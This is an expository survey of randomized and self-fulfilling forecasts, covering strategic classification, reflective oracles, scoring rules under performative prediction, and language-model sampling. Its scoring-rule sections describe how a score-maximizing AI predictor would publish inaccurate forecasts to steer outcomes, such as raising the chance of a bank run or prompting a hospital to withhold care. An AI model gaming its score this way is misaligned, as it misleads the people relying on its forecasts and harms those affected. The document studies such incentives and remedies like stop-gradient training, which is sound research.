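In other settings the person making predictions does better by revealing the draw. One is *strategic classification*, in which applicants change the information they are judged on to win approval. For example, a lender might use credit records to predict who will repay, and applicants might open or close accounts to improve their records without becoming more likely to repay.

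*Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (Ahmadi, Blum and Yang, 2024) models this as a game between a lender, an adversary and an applicant. In each round, the lender assigns a probability to each possible approval rule. The adversary, who knows these probabilities, then picks the next applicant, including her original record and whether she is qualified. The applicant alters her record if doing so improves her chance of approval. The lender sees only the altered record, decides, and then learns whether the applicant was qualified.

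The lender's *regret* is the number of mistakes it makes minus the number the best single rule would have made if the same applicants had responded to that rule. If regret grows in proportion to the number of applicants, T, the lender never learns to do as well as the best rule.

Ahmadi and colleagues compare two protocols. In one, applicants respond to the odds before the lender draws a rule. In the other, the lender draws a rule and shows it to applicants before they respond.

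Their proof that hiding the draw can be costly uses a star-shaped network of records, which ten types of account can illustrate. Some applicants have no account and can open any one of the ten. Others have one account and can close it, but have no time to open another. These changes cost nothing. The lender chooses among ten rules, each of which approves only the holders of one type of account. If the lender hides the draw, the adversary can pick the next applicant as follows:

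- If people with no account have at least a 50% chance of approval, the adversary sends an unqualified person with an account. She can close it and get at least that chance.
- If instead the holders of some account have at least a 50% chance, the adversary sends an unqualified person who has that account.
- If everyone's chance is below 50%, the adversary sends a qualified person with no account. Whatever she does, the lender will probably reject her.

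The lender is therefore wrong at least half the time. But in each round, at most one of the ten rules would have made a mistake, so the best rule makes at most T/10 mistakes. Regret is at least T/2 − T/10, or 400 mistakes for every 1,000 applicants. If altering a record costs applicants slightly more than half of what approval is worth to them, then by a similar argument the lender is still wrong about a quarter of the time.

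Now suppose the lender draws each of the ten rules with equal odds. If it hides the draw, a qualified person with no account can only guess which one to open, and the lender wrongly rejects her 90% of the time. If it reveals the draw, she opens the right account and gets her loan. Either way, an unqualified person who already has an account gets a loan 10% of the time. So revealing the draw removes the mistakes about qualified applicants and, in this example, adds none about the unqualified ones the adversary would send.

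Showing applicants the drawn rule also has a more general advantage, because the lottery's average number of mistakes is then the average for the rules in it. The lender can therefore use standard learning methods, which gradually shift the odds towards rules with better records. If applicants see only the odds, they respond to the whole mixture, and a mixture of good rules may do badly.

The lender still sees altered records and may not know what an applicant would have done under another rule. Ahmadi and colleagues solve this by approving everyone at a few randomly chosen times. Applicants have no reason to alter their records at those times, so the lender can check how every rule would have treated them. Apart from logarithmic factors in the number of rules or applicants, the lender's regret grows like T^(2/3) if the adversary fixes the sequence of applicants in advance, and like T^(3/4)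 if the adversary adapts to past events.

Hutton, Melrod and Shao (2026), in *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification*, improve this to √(T log|H|) against an adaptive adversary, where |H| is the number of rules. This matches the best possible rate when nobody alters a record. They observe that people alter their records only to get approved, so anyone the lender rejects must have shown her original record. The lender can therefore learn from every rejection too, and needs to approve everyone less often.

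| Protocol | How regret grows with T | Increase if T grows a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants see only the odds | T (at least, in the worst case) | 100 times |
| Applicants see the draw, Ahmadi and colleagues, adaptive adversary | T^(3/4) | about 32 times |
| Applicants see the draw, Ahmadi and colleagues, fixed sequence | T^(2/3) | about 22 times |
| Applicants see the draw, Hutton and colleagues, adaptive adversary | T^(1/2) | 10 times |

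To achieve the best rate, the lender must use a rule outside its original list, such as approving everyone. Hutton and colleagues prove that a lender limited to the listed rules has higher regret in some cases, until T reaches roughly |H|²/log|H|. With 1,000 rules, that is on the order of 145,000 applicants.

Revealing the draw doesn't make gaming harmless either. Suppose one of 1,000 rules would never make a mistake. If nobody altered a record, the lender could follow the majority of the rules that had made no mistakes so far. Each error would eliminate at least half of those rules, so the lender would make at most ten errors. Hutton and colleagues construct cases with gaming in which any lender's expected mistakes grow at least as fast as √T, until they are comparable to the number of rules. This is the first such lower bound that also covers lenders who randomize.

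Applicants may also know neither the current rule nor its odds, and respond to the past rules they remember. In *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025), they respond to a weighted average of those rules, with a discount factor γ that is closer to 1 when memories are longer. Hiding the current rule can multiply the lender's mistakes by 1/(1 − γ) compared with revealing it, or ten if γ is 0.9.

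### Why the direction reverses

In the calibration game, the rain-maker is the only one who reacts to the forecast, and he wants it to be wrong. The lender faces an adversary and an applicant, and reveals the draw only to the applicant. The adversary must pick the applicant without knowing which rule will apply. If he saw the draw too, he could pick an applicant in every round who would make the drawn rule fail, just as the rain-maker does with the forecast. In the example with ten accounts, the lender would make a mistake about every applicant, while the best rule would make at most one mistake per ten applicants.

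Applicants only want approval. Qualified applicants and the lender want the same result, and the lender can predict how even unqualified applicants will respond. Ahmadi and colleagues describe the lender as "colluding" with the applicants against the adversary.

Above all, the report doesn't change an applicant's true label. Seeing the rule may lead her to open an account, but before the draw, the adversary had already settled whether she would repay. The rain-maker, by contrast, controls the event being forecast. A borrower who always did the opposite of what the lender predicted would be a yes-or-no contrarian, and revealing the draw to her would make every prediction false. If she had to decide before seeing the draw, a lender who tossed a fair coin would be right half the time.

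Hiding the draw can help a lender whose applicants come from a fixed population, so the adversary's role matters as well. Geary and Gouk (2025) show in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* that when applicants know the odds but not the draw, the best lottery is never worse than the best single rule and is sometimes better. In one of their examples, unqualified applicants form a cluster in the middle of a scale, with qualified ones on both sides. The best single cutoff separates the cluster from one of the qualified groups, but every unqualified applicant can cross it, and it misclassifies 61% of people. An even lottery between cutoffs on either side of the cluster misclassifies 50%, because no one in the cluster can satisfy both. If the lender revealed each draw, applicants would cross whichever cutoff applied, and the error rate would return to 61%.

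Geary and Gouk also show when hiding the draw helps in an even lottery between two rules. Hiding it changes some applicants' behaviour or chances of approval, and this reduces errors if more of those affected are unqualified than qualified, with some groups counted twice. In the example with ten accounts, the adversary can keep sending qualified people whom hiding the draw would hurt, but a lender with a fixed population may find that hiding it mostly deters unqualified applicants. In tests on three datasets, lotteries between two decision trees beat the best single tree when gaming was neither very easy nor very hard.

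The lender has to make a fresh draw for each applicant. Geary and Gouk found that keeping one fixed rule secret could work even better while applicants acted alone, but the advantage disappeared once they pooled a few observations. Applicants can work out a fixed rule by pooling observations, but if the lender draws again for each person, they can learn only the odds, which they already know.

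## Random yes-or-no answers about a probability

A forecaster can answer a question about a probability, such as "Is the chance above 30%?", with a randomly drawn "yes" or "no". *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) describes a theoretical device that does this, designed for computer programs that have to predict one another.

They illustrate the problem with Matching Pennies, a game in which two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose each player is a program with a copy of the other's code. If each runs the other's code to predict its choice, the first program simulates the second, which simulates the first, and so on forever. Two deterministic programs couldn't both predict correctly anyway, because the one about to lose would have switched.

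Fallenstein and colleagues therefore let the programs consult an *oracle*, an imaginary device that answers certain questions in a single step. They call theirs *reflective* because it answers questions about programs that may consult the same oracle.

### The rule and a defiant program

A query consists of a program that outputs 0 or 1 and a threshold p. The question is whether the chance that the program outputs 1 is above p. That chance covers everything random about the run, including the program's own coin tosses and the answers it gets from the oracle. The oracle must follow this rule:

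- If the chance is above p, it answers "above" with certainty.
- If the chance is below p, it answers "below" with certainty.
- If the chance is exactly p, it may give either answer, with any odds.

Now suppose that a program D queries the oracle about D itself, with p = 0.3, and does the opposite of the answer. It outputs 0 after "above" and 1 after "below". (A theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene guarantees that a program can contain its own full description.)

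Let a be the probability that the oracle answers "above". The chance that D outputs 1 is then 1 − a. If the oracle always answered "above", D would never output 1, and the rule would require "below". If it always answered "below", D would always output 1, and the rule would require "above". So the oracle must randomize, which the rule permits only when the chance is exactly 30%. This gives 1 − a = 0.3, so the oracle answers "above" 70% of the time.

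Fallenstein and colleagues use a threshold of 50%, which makes the two answers equally likely. In *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) add that every reflective oracle must give the two answers with equal probability for such a program.

With an obedient program, which outputs 1 after "above" and 0 after "below", the oracle can always answer "above", always answer "below", or answer "above" with probability exactly p. The post *a correlated analogue of reflective oracles* gives this example for a threshold of 50%. All three strategies satisfy the rule, like the newspaper's three self-consistent forecasts of a bank run, so the rule alone doesn't determine which one the oracle uses.

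### One oracle for all programs

Solving one equation gives the odds for D. But there are infinitely many programs, and their queries to the oracle about one another can be circular. Fallenstein and colleagues use Kakutani's fixed point theorem to prove that some oracle satisfies the rule for all programs at once.

An infinite table could list, for each program, a guess at the chance that it outputs 1 and, for each query, the chance that the oracle answers "above". We can revise any such table as follows.

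- For a query, compare the guessed chance with the threshold. The revised odds are 100% if the chance is higher, 0% if it is lower, and anything from 0% to 100% if the two are equal.
- For a program, look one step ahead. If the next step is a coin toss, the revised chance is the average of the guesses for the two ways the program could continue. If the next step is a query, weight that average by the table's odds for the query. If the program has finished, the revised chance is simply its output, 0 or 1.

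Because the choice is free at equality, a table can have many acceptable revisions. If a table is one of its own acceptable revisions, its odds define a reflective oracle.

The revised odds jump from 0% to 100% as a guess passes the threshold, so Brouwer's theorem doesn't apply. Kakutani's theorem allows the jump if every value in between is acceptable at the threshold. More precisely, every table must have an acceptable revision, and any average of two acceptable revisions must also be acceptable. The oracle therefore needs the whole range of odds at equality. Fallenstein writes in *Multibit reflective oracles* that this freedom is crucial for avoiding contradictions like the one D could otherwise cause.

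The theorem also requires that if a sequence of tables and their revisions approach limits, the limiting revision is acceptable for the limiting table. This holds because guesses that approach a figure above p eventually all stay above p. From then on the revised odds are all 100%, and so is their limit. Because the table is infinite, the proof uses Ky Fan's 1952 extension of Kakutani's theorem to infinitely many dimensions.

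A square graph can show the argument for D alone, with the oracle's probability of answering "above" on the horizontal axis and the probability the rule then requires on the vertical axis. The required probability is 100% when the oracle answers "above" less than 70% of the time, and 0% when it does so more often. The graph looks like that of a threshold contrarian, except that a vertical line at 70% joins the two levels. This line crosses the diagonal at the point where both probabilities are 70%.

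Fallenstein and colleagues also give a more concrete proof for many finite lists of queries, which turns the search for the odds into a game. For D, the game has three players. The first chooses the oracle's answer. If she chooses "below", she gets 0.3 for certain. If she chooses "above", she gets 1 if a second player, her copy, chooses "below", and nothing otherwise. The third player plays a version of Matching Pennies against the copy, with payoffs that make the copy use the same odds as the first player in any Nash equilibrium.

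If the first player always chose the same answer, whether "above" or "below", her copy would too, and she would do better by switching. She is willing to randomize only if the copy chooses "below" 30% of the time, and since the copy matches her, she also chooses "below" 30% of the time. Any method for finding Nash equilibria will therefore find the oracle's odds.

### Before and after the draw

Fallenstein and colleagues read "above" as "at least p" and "below" as "at most p". Since D outputs 1 exactly 30% of the time, both answers are true of the chance before the draw, but the chance is very different after the draw.

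| Answer D receives | Runs out of 1,000 | Chance of a 1 before the draw | Chance of a 1 after the draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Above" | about 700 | 30% | 0% |
| "Below" | about 300 | 30% | 100% |

Anyone who sees the answer D receives can tell what D will do, but only by expecting the opposite of what the answer suggests. Someone who took "above" as a sign that a 1 was fairly likely would be wrong every time.

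The oracle's odds of answering "above" make D's chance of outputting 1 equal to the threshold in the question. With a threshold of 30%, the oracle answers "above" 70% of the time, and D outputs 1 on 30% of runs. With a threshold of 10%, the oracle would answer "above" 90% of the time, and D would output 1 on 10% of runs. This isn't average consistency either, because the oracle doesn't answer "above" as often as D outputs 1, in the way that the town council set the odds of a "yes" to match how often the car park filled.

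The post on correlated oracles imposes the stronger condition that each answer be correct given that the oracle returned it. No oracle can meet this condition for D. To avoid such paradoxes, the post bans queries that depend on their own answers. The ban also excludes the obedient program, even though either answer about it would be correct after the draw.

Programs can still query the oracle about each other. Suppose two programs are each designed to output the same digit as the other. An ordinary reflective oracle can make both always output 1, both always output 0, or each output 1 independently half the time, in which case they match only half the time. Under the stronger condition, the oracle could also toss one coin and give both programs the same advice based on the result. The programs would then always match, and the advice to each would be correct given that the program had received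 it. This is a correlated equilibrium, with the oracle as the mediator.

### Why each query needs a fresh draw

Fallenstein and colleagues require separate calls to get independent answers, even when the query is the same. If an observer makes D's query and hears "above", D still has a 30% chance of outputting 1, because D will get its own draw, and only someone who sees that draw can predict the output. The observer's answer is therefore true both before and after he hears it.

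Suppose the oracle instead drew one answer for each query and repeated it to everyone. If that answer were "above", D would output 0 on every run, making the answer false. Anyone could also predict D by making the same query and expecting D to do the opposite.

The same problem would arise in Matching Pennies. Each program can query the oracle on whether the other's chance of playing heads is above 50%, and choose its best response to the answer. If the oracle draws a fresh random answer for each query, the only consistent result is that both play heads half the time. If it repeated its answers, one program could make the same query as the other, work out the other's choice and win. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that programs choosing their best responses this way play a Nash equilibrium of whatever game they are in. The oracle supplies the randomness in their mixed strategies, so the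 programs don't need their own source of randomness.

Fresh draws also change the odds when a program repeats a query. Suppose a program asks about itself twice, with a threshold of 30%, and outputs 1 only if both answers are "below". If the oracle answers "above" with probability a, the program outputs 1 with probability (1 − a)², so a must be about 45% to bring that probability to 30%. If the second answer always repeated the first, a would have to be 70%, as for D. If the number of queries a program can make is limited, its probability of outputting 1 is a polynomial in the oracle's answer probabilities, so it varies continuously with them.

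An observer can also use the oracle to find D's probability by repeated halving, asking whether it is above 50% (the oracle answers "below"), then above 25% ("above"), and so on. None of these answers is random, because none of the thresholds is exactly 30%. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024) note in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* that the search still converges if a threshold equals the probability exactly. The answer at that threshold may be random, but the later answers lead back to the right figure.

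### Approximating the oracle

No computer can run a reflective oracle. Suppose a program could calculate the oracle's probability of answering "above" for every query. Then a version of D with a threshold of 50% could calculate this probability for its own query instead of consulting the oracle, and output 0 if it is more than 50% and 1 otherwise. This program is not random, so its chance of outputting 1 is either 0% or 100%, and the oracle must give the correct answer with certainty. But the program outputs 0 if that answer is "above" and 1 if it is "below", so the answer is wrong.

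Leike and colleagues nevertheless prove that some reflective oracle is *limit computable*. A program can produce provisional odds that converge to the correct ones, but nobody can tell how long it must run to get close. At stage k, their algorithm searches tables that give odds for the first k queries in multiples of 1/2ᵏ. It runs each program for k steps and rejects any table that already breaks the rule. It then extends a surviving table to the next stage, and backtracks if it reaches a dead end. It can backtrack to each stage only finitely many times, so each stage's table eventually stops changing.

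*Resource-Limited Reflective Oracles*, a short post, sketches a computable version that covers only programs with a limited running time. A program can't exceed its limit by querying the oracle about slower programs. The post calls its results very preliminary, and a commenter doubts that its existence proof is rigorous.

Wyeth and colleagues extend the oracle to programs with more than two possible outputs, and prove that a limit-computable version still exists. They also show that players who learn about one another in a repeated game eventually play almost as in a Nash equilibrium, if they choose their best responses and their beliefs cover every strategy that programs can compute with the oracle. But all the players must use the same oracle, an assumption that Wyeth and colleagues concede is hard to justify. The assumption matters because oracles that satisfy the same rule can disagree.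 For the obedient program, one oracle's answers could imply that it always outputs 1, and another's that it always outputs 0. Sharing an oracle is easier to defend when an agent predicts its own behaviour, which they also study. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) also uses reflective oracles, in a theory of how several agents learn together.

In *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, Kusum (2026) returns to ordinary forecasting, in which a predictor gives the probability that the next digit in a sequence of 0s and 1s will be a 1. Solomonoff induction is an idealized method that combines a vast range of hypotheses about the sequence, giving more weight to those with shorter descriptions. In *Forum Digest*, jessicata (2015) explains that the method loses its guarantee of accuracy when the process that produces the digits contains the predictor. With a reflective oracle,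 the hypotheses that the predictor combines include the predictor itself and any hypothesis that a program can compute from its forecasts.

Kusum shows that this predictor can learn a rule that covers only some of the digits, such as "every digit in an even position repeats the one before", even if the other digits follow no computable pattern. The ordinary Solomonoff predictor can fail to learn this rule when someone uses its forecasts to choose the digits in odd positions.

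The new predictor is also calibrated on every sequence, meaning that its errors average out to zero under any computable weighting based on the forecast's size, as long as the total weight keeps growing. If its forecasts near 70% were persistently too high, a predictor that made the same forecasts but slightly lowered those near 70% would gain an unlimited lead in accuracy. This can't happen because that second predictor is one of the hypotheses the new predictor combines, and the new predictor can never fall more than a fixed amount behind any of them.

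Computable weightings are always continuous, so this is a form of the calibration that Foster and Hart's deterministic methods achieve.

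## Which report a predictor scored for accuracy would choose

A reflective oracle randomizes because its definition requires it. A human expert or an AI system that earns points for accuracy can choose any report, and might randomize, publish a probability, or do neither, depending on which report scores best.

### Proper scoring rules

A *scoring rule* turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. One common rule is the squared error, a penalty of (p − y)², where p is the published probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who publishes 70% pays 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. If the event has chance q whatever the forecaster publishes, the expected penalty is

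q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

Only the first term depends on p, so the forecaster does best by publishing p = q. A scoring rule is *strictly proper* if honest reporting is the only way to get the best expected score, as it is here. The logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, is also strictly proper. Marking yes-or-no answers right or wrong doesn't have this property, because the best answer is "yes" whether the forecaster thinks the probability is 51% or 99%.

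If people react to the forecast, q becomes r(p), and the expected penalty is

L(p) = (p − r(p))² + r(p)(1 − r(p)).

Now both terms depend on the report. The first measures how wrong the report is, and the second measures how uncertain the outcome is, which is largest when the chance is 50%. A self-consistent report makes the first term zero, but a forecaster can also lower the penalty by making the outcome more predictable.

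### When a lottery improves the score

If people react to the report drawn, a lottery's expected penalty is Σ w(m) L(m). Like the lottery's average error, this can't be lower than it would be for the best single report in the lottery. The predictor therefore has no reason to randomize, and is indifferent to doing so only among reports that tie for best. The argument works for any scoring rule, because it assumes only that the outcome depends on the report drawn and not on its probability of being drawn.

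Against the threshold contrarian, such a predictor would publish exactly 50% every time, with a penalty of 0.25, and the event would never happen.

The argument fails if people react to the published lottery while the draw stays sealed, because changing the odds then changes what happens after every draw. Suppose the town council posts only its device's odds w of giving "yes", and the car park fills with chance 0.7 − 0.5w. The sealed word is right with probability

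w(0.7 − 0.5w) + (1 − w)(0.3 + 0.5w) = 0.3 + 0.9w − w².

The word is right most often at w = 45%, on just over 50% of days. Without randomizing, the council's best option is always to choose "no", which is right on 30% of days. But w = 45% doesn't quite give average consistency, because the car park fills on 47.5% of days, not 45%.

Suppose a predictor is scored by squared error and can draw its forecast from a sealed lottery over probabilities. If the chance of the event stays the same, publishing the lottery's average forecast always gives a lower expected penalty than drawing from the lottery, because variation among the draws adds to the penalty. Randomizing can help only if people react differently to the lottery than to its average.

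Suppose the authorities impose distancing whenever the lottery has at least a 50% chance of producing a forecast of 50% or more. A predictor could draw 0% and 50% with equal odds. The authorities would act, infections would stay low, and the expected penalty would be 0.125, half that of the best single report. But the average forecast would be 25% for an event that would not happen. A predictor scored for accuracy may therefore randomize without choosing the odds that make its forecasts match the outcomes.

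### Why the best score requires a wrong report

For the small road, where r(p) = 0.9 − 0.5p, the expected penalty simplifies to

L(p) = 0.9 − 2.3p + 2p².

The expected penalty is lowest at p = 57.5%, not at the self-consistent 60%. Publishing 57.5% raises the chance of a jam to 61.25%, so the report is nearly four points too low. The extra drivers make the outcome slightly easier to predict by making a jam more likely, and this lowers the penalty by more than the error raises it. The penalty falls only from 0.24 to 0.23875, but a predictor that optimizes its score would still choose 57.5%.

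When r is smooth, setting the slope of L to zero gives the size of the error at any best report strictly between 0% and 100%:

p − r(p) = r′(p)(p − 1/2),

where r′(p) is the slope of the reaction function. The best report is therefore self-consistent only if it is exactly 50% or the reaction happens to be flat there. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a general version of this result. For any smooth strictly proper scoring rule, if nature picks a smooth reaction function at random from a sufficiently varied family, the probability that such a best report is self-consistent is zero. They also show that for every strictly proper rule and every fixed point between 0% and 100%, some mild reaction function has that point as its only fixed point and yet rewards a different report.

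Under squared error with two outcomes, the best-scoring report differs from the event's resulting chance by at most half the steepest slope of r, the function that gives the event's chance for each report. If raising the report by one percentage point changes the chance by at most a quarter of a point, the best-scoring report can be wrong by up to 12.5 points. For the logarithmic score, the limit is about 5.6 points.

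A forecast that slightly reinforces itself can reach the first limit. Suppose publishing a probability p makes the chance of a bank run r(p) = 0.625 + 0.25p. The self-consistent report is then about 83%, but the newspaper would score better by publishing 100%, which would make the chance of a run 87.5%.

The newspaper with three self-consistent reports, at 10%, 60% and 90%, has an even worse incentive. Under squared error, its best report is 100%, which raises the chance of a run to 94.6%, the highest that any report can produce. Under the logarithmic score, which has no upper limit on its penalty for false certainty, it would publish about 97%, and the chance of a run would be about 94%. Even a newspaper with no wish to harm the bank would make a run as likely as it could, or nearly so, because an almost certain run is easier to predict.

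Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated forecasts with five possible outcomes, using 948 random linear reaction functions and squared error. The median distance between the best-scoring forecast and the resulting probabilities was 0.076, equivalent to overstating one outcome's probability by about five percentage points and understating another's by the same amount. Real reactions may be very different from these random functions, so the simulation shows only that sizeable errors don't require a specially chosen example.

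### Better scoring rules

For two outcomes, a principal who knows the reaction's maximum slope can choose a strictly proper rule that keeps the error as small as desired. Oesterheld and colleagues use rules whose penalty for a small misstatement grows exponentially with the probability. To keep errors within one percentage point when the slope can be as large as one half, such a rule must penalize a small misstatement about 4,000 times as heavily when the true chance is two thirds as when it is one half. Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that every rule with this kind of guarantee has very uneven penalties, and that with three or more outcomes no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

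Boeken and colleagues propose scoring only the gap between the forecast and the probabilities it produces, so that the forecaster gains nothing from a more predictable outcome. For a yes-or-no event, this is possible when two independent outcomes y₁ and y₂ follow the same report. The product

(p − y₁)(p − y₂)

has an average of (p − r(p))², the first term of L alone. If the navigation system's operators used this penalty on pairs of similar nights, the best report would be 60%. They couldn't use it for a single election, which produces only one outcome.

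Asking for conditional forecasts doesn't remove the incentive either. Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, gives the example of a hospital whose patients have a 90% chance of dying, or 20% with extra care. If the predictor reports both figures honestly, the hospital provides the extra care, and the expected squared error is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. If the predictor instead claims that extra care would raise the risk above 90%, the hospital withholds it. The forecast for patients without extra care is then correct, and its expected squared error is only 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09.

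Hudson proposes having two predictors compete, each scored on how much it beats the other. A more predictable outcome helps both equally, so neither gains by steering the hospital. With suitable rules for handling disagreements, the hospital chooses the better treatment in every equilibrium, though the proof assumes that both predictors know the true probabilities.

### Training that ignores the forecast's effect

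Another approach changes how the predictor learns. The slope of the expected penalty has two parts:

L′(p) = 2(p − r(p)) + r′(p)(1 − 2p).

The first part comes from the error in the report, and the second from the report's effect on the outcome. If training uses only the first part, it stops exactly where p = r(p). Programmers call leaving out the second part a *stop-gradient*, after a software command that treats a quantity as constant when calculating how to adjust a model. For the small road, training leads to 57.5% with both parts and 60% with a stop-gradient.

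In ordinary training on observed outcomes, the system publishes a probability p, the outcome y occurs, and the training algorithm adjusts p to reduce (p − y)² with y held fixed. Treutlein and Hudson, in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, model this as a game between two parts of a predictor. One part chooses a report to match the current belief, and the other updates the belief to match what the report would cause. If they choose simultaneously, the only possible equilibrium is a self-consistent report. If the first part can anticipate the second part's response, it chooses the best-scoring report instead.

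This protection is easy to lose. Many forms of reinforcement learning try different reports and make those with better scores more frequent, which favors reports that improve their own scores by affecting the outcome. Training several systems and keeping the one that scored best in use has the same effect. Hudson adds that a system might search for high-scoring reports when it runs, or might learn from historical data and then generalize badly once its forecasts affect outcomes.

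Stop-gradient training also doesn't ensure a good outcome when there are several fixed points. The newspaper's forecast would settle at 10% if it started below 60%, and at 90% if it started above. Oesterheld and colleagues still consider this safer than maximizing the score, because the report is accurate and the training doesn't select a fixed point to serve a goal. In their model of a prediction market, traders who each have little influence on the forecast gain almost nothing by steering events, so the forecast also ends up close to a fixed point.

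### Retraining when there is no fixed point

Stop-gradient training has no stable forecast to settle on against the threshold contrarian, so a forecaster who refits only to the latest outcomes keeps swinging between 0% and 100%.

Correcting only a fraction h of the error narrows the swings but doesn't end them. The forecasts settle into alternating between a lower figure a and a higher figure b, where

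b = a + h(1 − a) and a = (1 − h)b.

These equations give b = 1/(2 − h) and a = (1 − h)/(2 − h).

| Fraction of the error corrected | Forecasts | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% and 100% | 1 |
| 50% | 33% and 67% | 0.44 |
| 10% | 47% and 53% | 0.28 |
| 1% | 49.7% and 50.3% | 0.25 |

The forecasts average 50% in every row, and the event happens half the time. Training aimed at a self-consistent report therefore produces forecasts that match the outcomes only on average, even though nobody randomizes them. When the corrections are small, the forecasts are also smoothly calibrated, like those of the forecaster who deliberately alternated between 50.01% and 49.99%.

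In the hospital example, the training method can greatly affect how many patients die. Suppose the hospital gives extra care only to patients whose published risk of death is above 70%, and that 20% of patients die with extra care and 90% die without it. No published risk is then self-consistent, and full retraining alternates between publishing 90% and 20%. A predictor that maximizes its score would publish exactly 70%, as Hudson points out, so no one would receive extra care and 90% would die every time. Retraining produces much less accurate forecasts, but the average death rate is lower, at 55%.

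Retraining can also miss a fixed point that exists, as it did with the varied crowd of drivers. If r(p) = 1 − p, a forecast of 50% is self-consistent, but a forecaster who starts at 30% publishes 70%, then 30%, and so on. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) shows that when reactions are linear, the fixed point can be calculated from two rounds of retraining, even if further retraining would never reach it. Here, raising the forecast from 30% to 70% lowers the probability of the outcome from 70% to 30%, so the slope is −1 and the forecast equals the probability at 50%.

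The same calculation gives 50% for the threshold contrarian's sequence of 0%, 100%, 0%, but that forecast is off by 50 percentage points. A forecaster who uses this calculation should therefore publish the result and check what happens.

### Sampled answers and stated percentages

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text and usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. A "yes" or "no" answer to a forecasting question is such a draw. An answer of "70%" is a published probability, though the model samples that figure too, so it can vary between runs. If the two kinds of answer agreed, a model that put the chance at 70% would answer "yes" on about 70% of runs.

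Recent measurements suggest that language models often don't choose answers at the frequencies they describe. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to choose answer A with probability 70% and B with probability 30%. It chose A in all 200 runs, though it gave the right percentages when asked to describe the distribution. Describing it required little more than repeating the prompt, so a better test asked the model to estimate how Americans had answered 100 survey questions. The average distance from the real results, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.22 when the model stated percentages and 0.46 when the researchers pooled the answers it gave while playing different respondents. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025) likewise found that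 most models' probabilities of answering "yes" were close to 0 or 1.

A model's answers can still be related to its percentages. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked models 16 differently worded questions about each of 500 cases in three areas, including kidney disease screening. They could predict the most capable models' decisions well from the probabilities those models stated. These models acted almost as if they said "yes" whenever their belief passed a threshold, while weaker models were noisier.

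Right-or-wrong marking rewards using a threshold, that is, always giving the more likely answer. If an event has a 70% chance whatever the model answers, always saying "yes" is right 70% of the time, but saying "yes" on a random 70% of runs is right only 58% of the time. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites theoretical work showing that such marking encourages models to guess instead of expressing uncertainty. Such marking may not be the main cause here, since Jang and colleagues also found the effect in a model that its developers say was trained on example answers, without reinforcement learning from human feedback.

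A council that wanted to choose randomly between "yes" and "no" therefore couldn't do so just by asking a language model the same question each morning. Telling the model to pick a random number first might not help either, because GPT-4o chose 42 in 78% of runs when Jang and colleagues asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100. The council could instead ask the model for a percentage and use a random number generator to choose "yes" or "no" with that probability.

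## Whether a known random draw gives a rational audience a reason to act

Suppose the town council chooses its notice with a random number generator and tells everyone. Each morning it posts something like "Yes. Our device had a 40% chance of giving this answer." Until now, visitors have treated the word as a considered opinion, and the car park has filled on 20% of "yes" days and 70% of "no" days. A visitor who considers that the word was drawn at random may see no reason to react to it.

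### The no-news argument

The case for ignoring the word has three premises:

- The audience knows the odds of each report.
- The draw is independent of everything else that matters to the audience.
- No one's payoff depends on the draw itself.

Let θ stand for everything else that matters to a visitor, such as the weather and how many other people will come. The chance of a "yes" is w whatever θ is, so Bayes' rule gives

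P(θ | yes) = w P(θ) / w = P(θ).

The same holds for "no". Visitors therefore have the same beliefs after either word, so the same choice is best for them in both cases. Someone who is exactly indifferent could let the word decide, but has no reason to. If everyone reasons like this, the car park fills equally often after "yes" and after "no".

Visitors may still react to the odds, because a council known to set them to match how often the car park fills is in effect publishing a probability. Let R(w) be the chance that the car park fills when the council publishes odds w. Forecasts and outcomes now match on average only if w = R(w), which is also the condition for a self-consistent published probability. With R(w) = 0.7 − 0.5w, the answer is 46.7% as before, but the car park now fills on 46.7% of days after either word, so the word adds no information to the published odds.

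The lottery also loses its main advantage if people react to its odds rather than to the word it draws. A downward jump in R can then leave no odds that make forecasts match outcomes on average, and the same problem can arise with a published probability. Such odds always exist when people react to the word.

The argument is valid, so anyone who thinks that the word should matter has to reject a premise.

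### Secret odds

Suppose that visitors know about the device but not about its setting. Today it gives "yes" with a chance of either 20% or 80%, and they consider the two settings equally likely. Before they read the notice, the expected odds are 50%. A "yes" is four times as likely under the higher setting, so after reading it they give that setting a probability of 80%. The expected odds rise to

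0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

After a "no", they fall to 0.32. If the council uses the higher setting when it expects a crowd, visitors have learned something about the crowd and have a reason to react. But if the council had published the setting, visitors would have known whether the odds were 20% or 80%, and the word would have added nothing. The word carries about 0.28 bits of information about the setting, and the setting itself carries one bit.

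This influence doesn't last if the council keeps the same setting for long. Each "yes" multiplies the odds in favour of the higher setting by four, and each "no" divides them by four. After four "yes" notices and one "no", the odds are 64 to 1, and visitors will learn very little from the next notice. If the setting is unrelated to the crowd, visitors gain nothing by guessing it.

An official can also make the draw informative by interfering with it. If he draws "no" on the morning of a festival, decides that "no" looks silly and draws again, the forecast he announces depends on what he knows about the festival.

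### Coordination

A visitor cares partly about what other people will do. Unless those people ignore the draw, what they do depends on it, so even a random word can help the visitor predict their behaviour.

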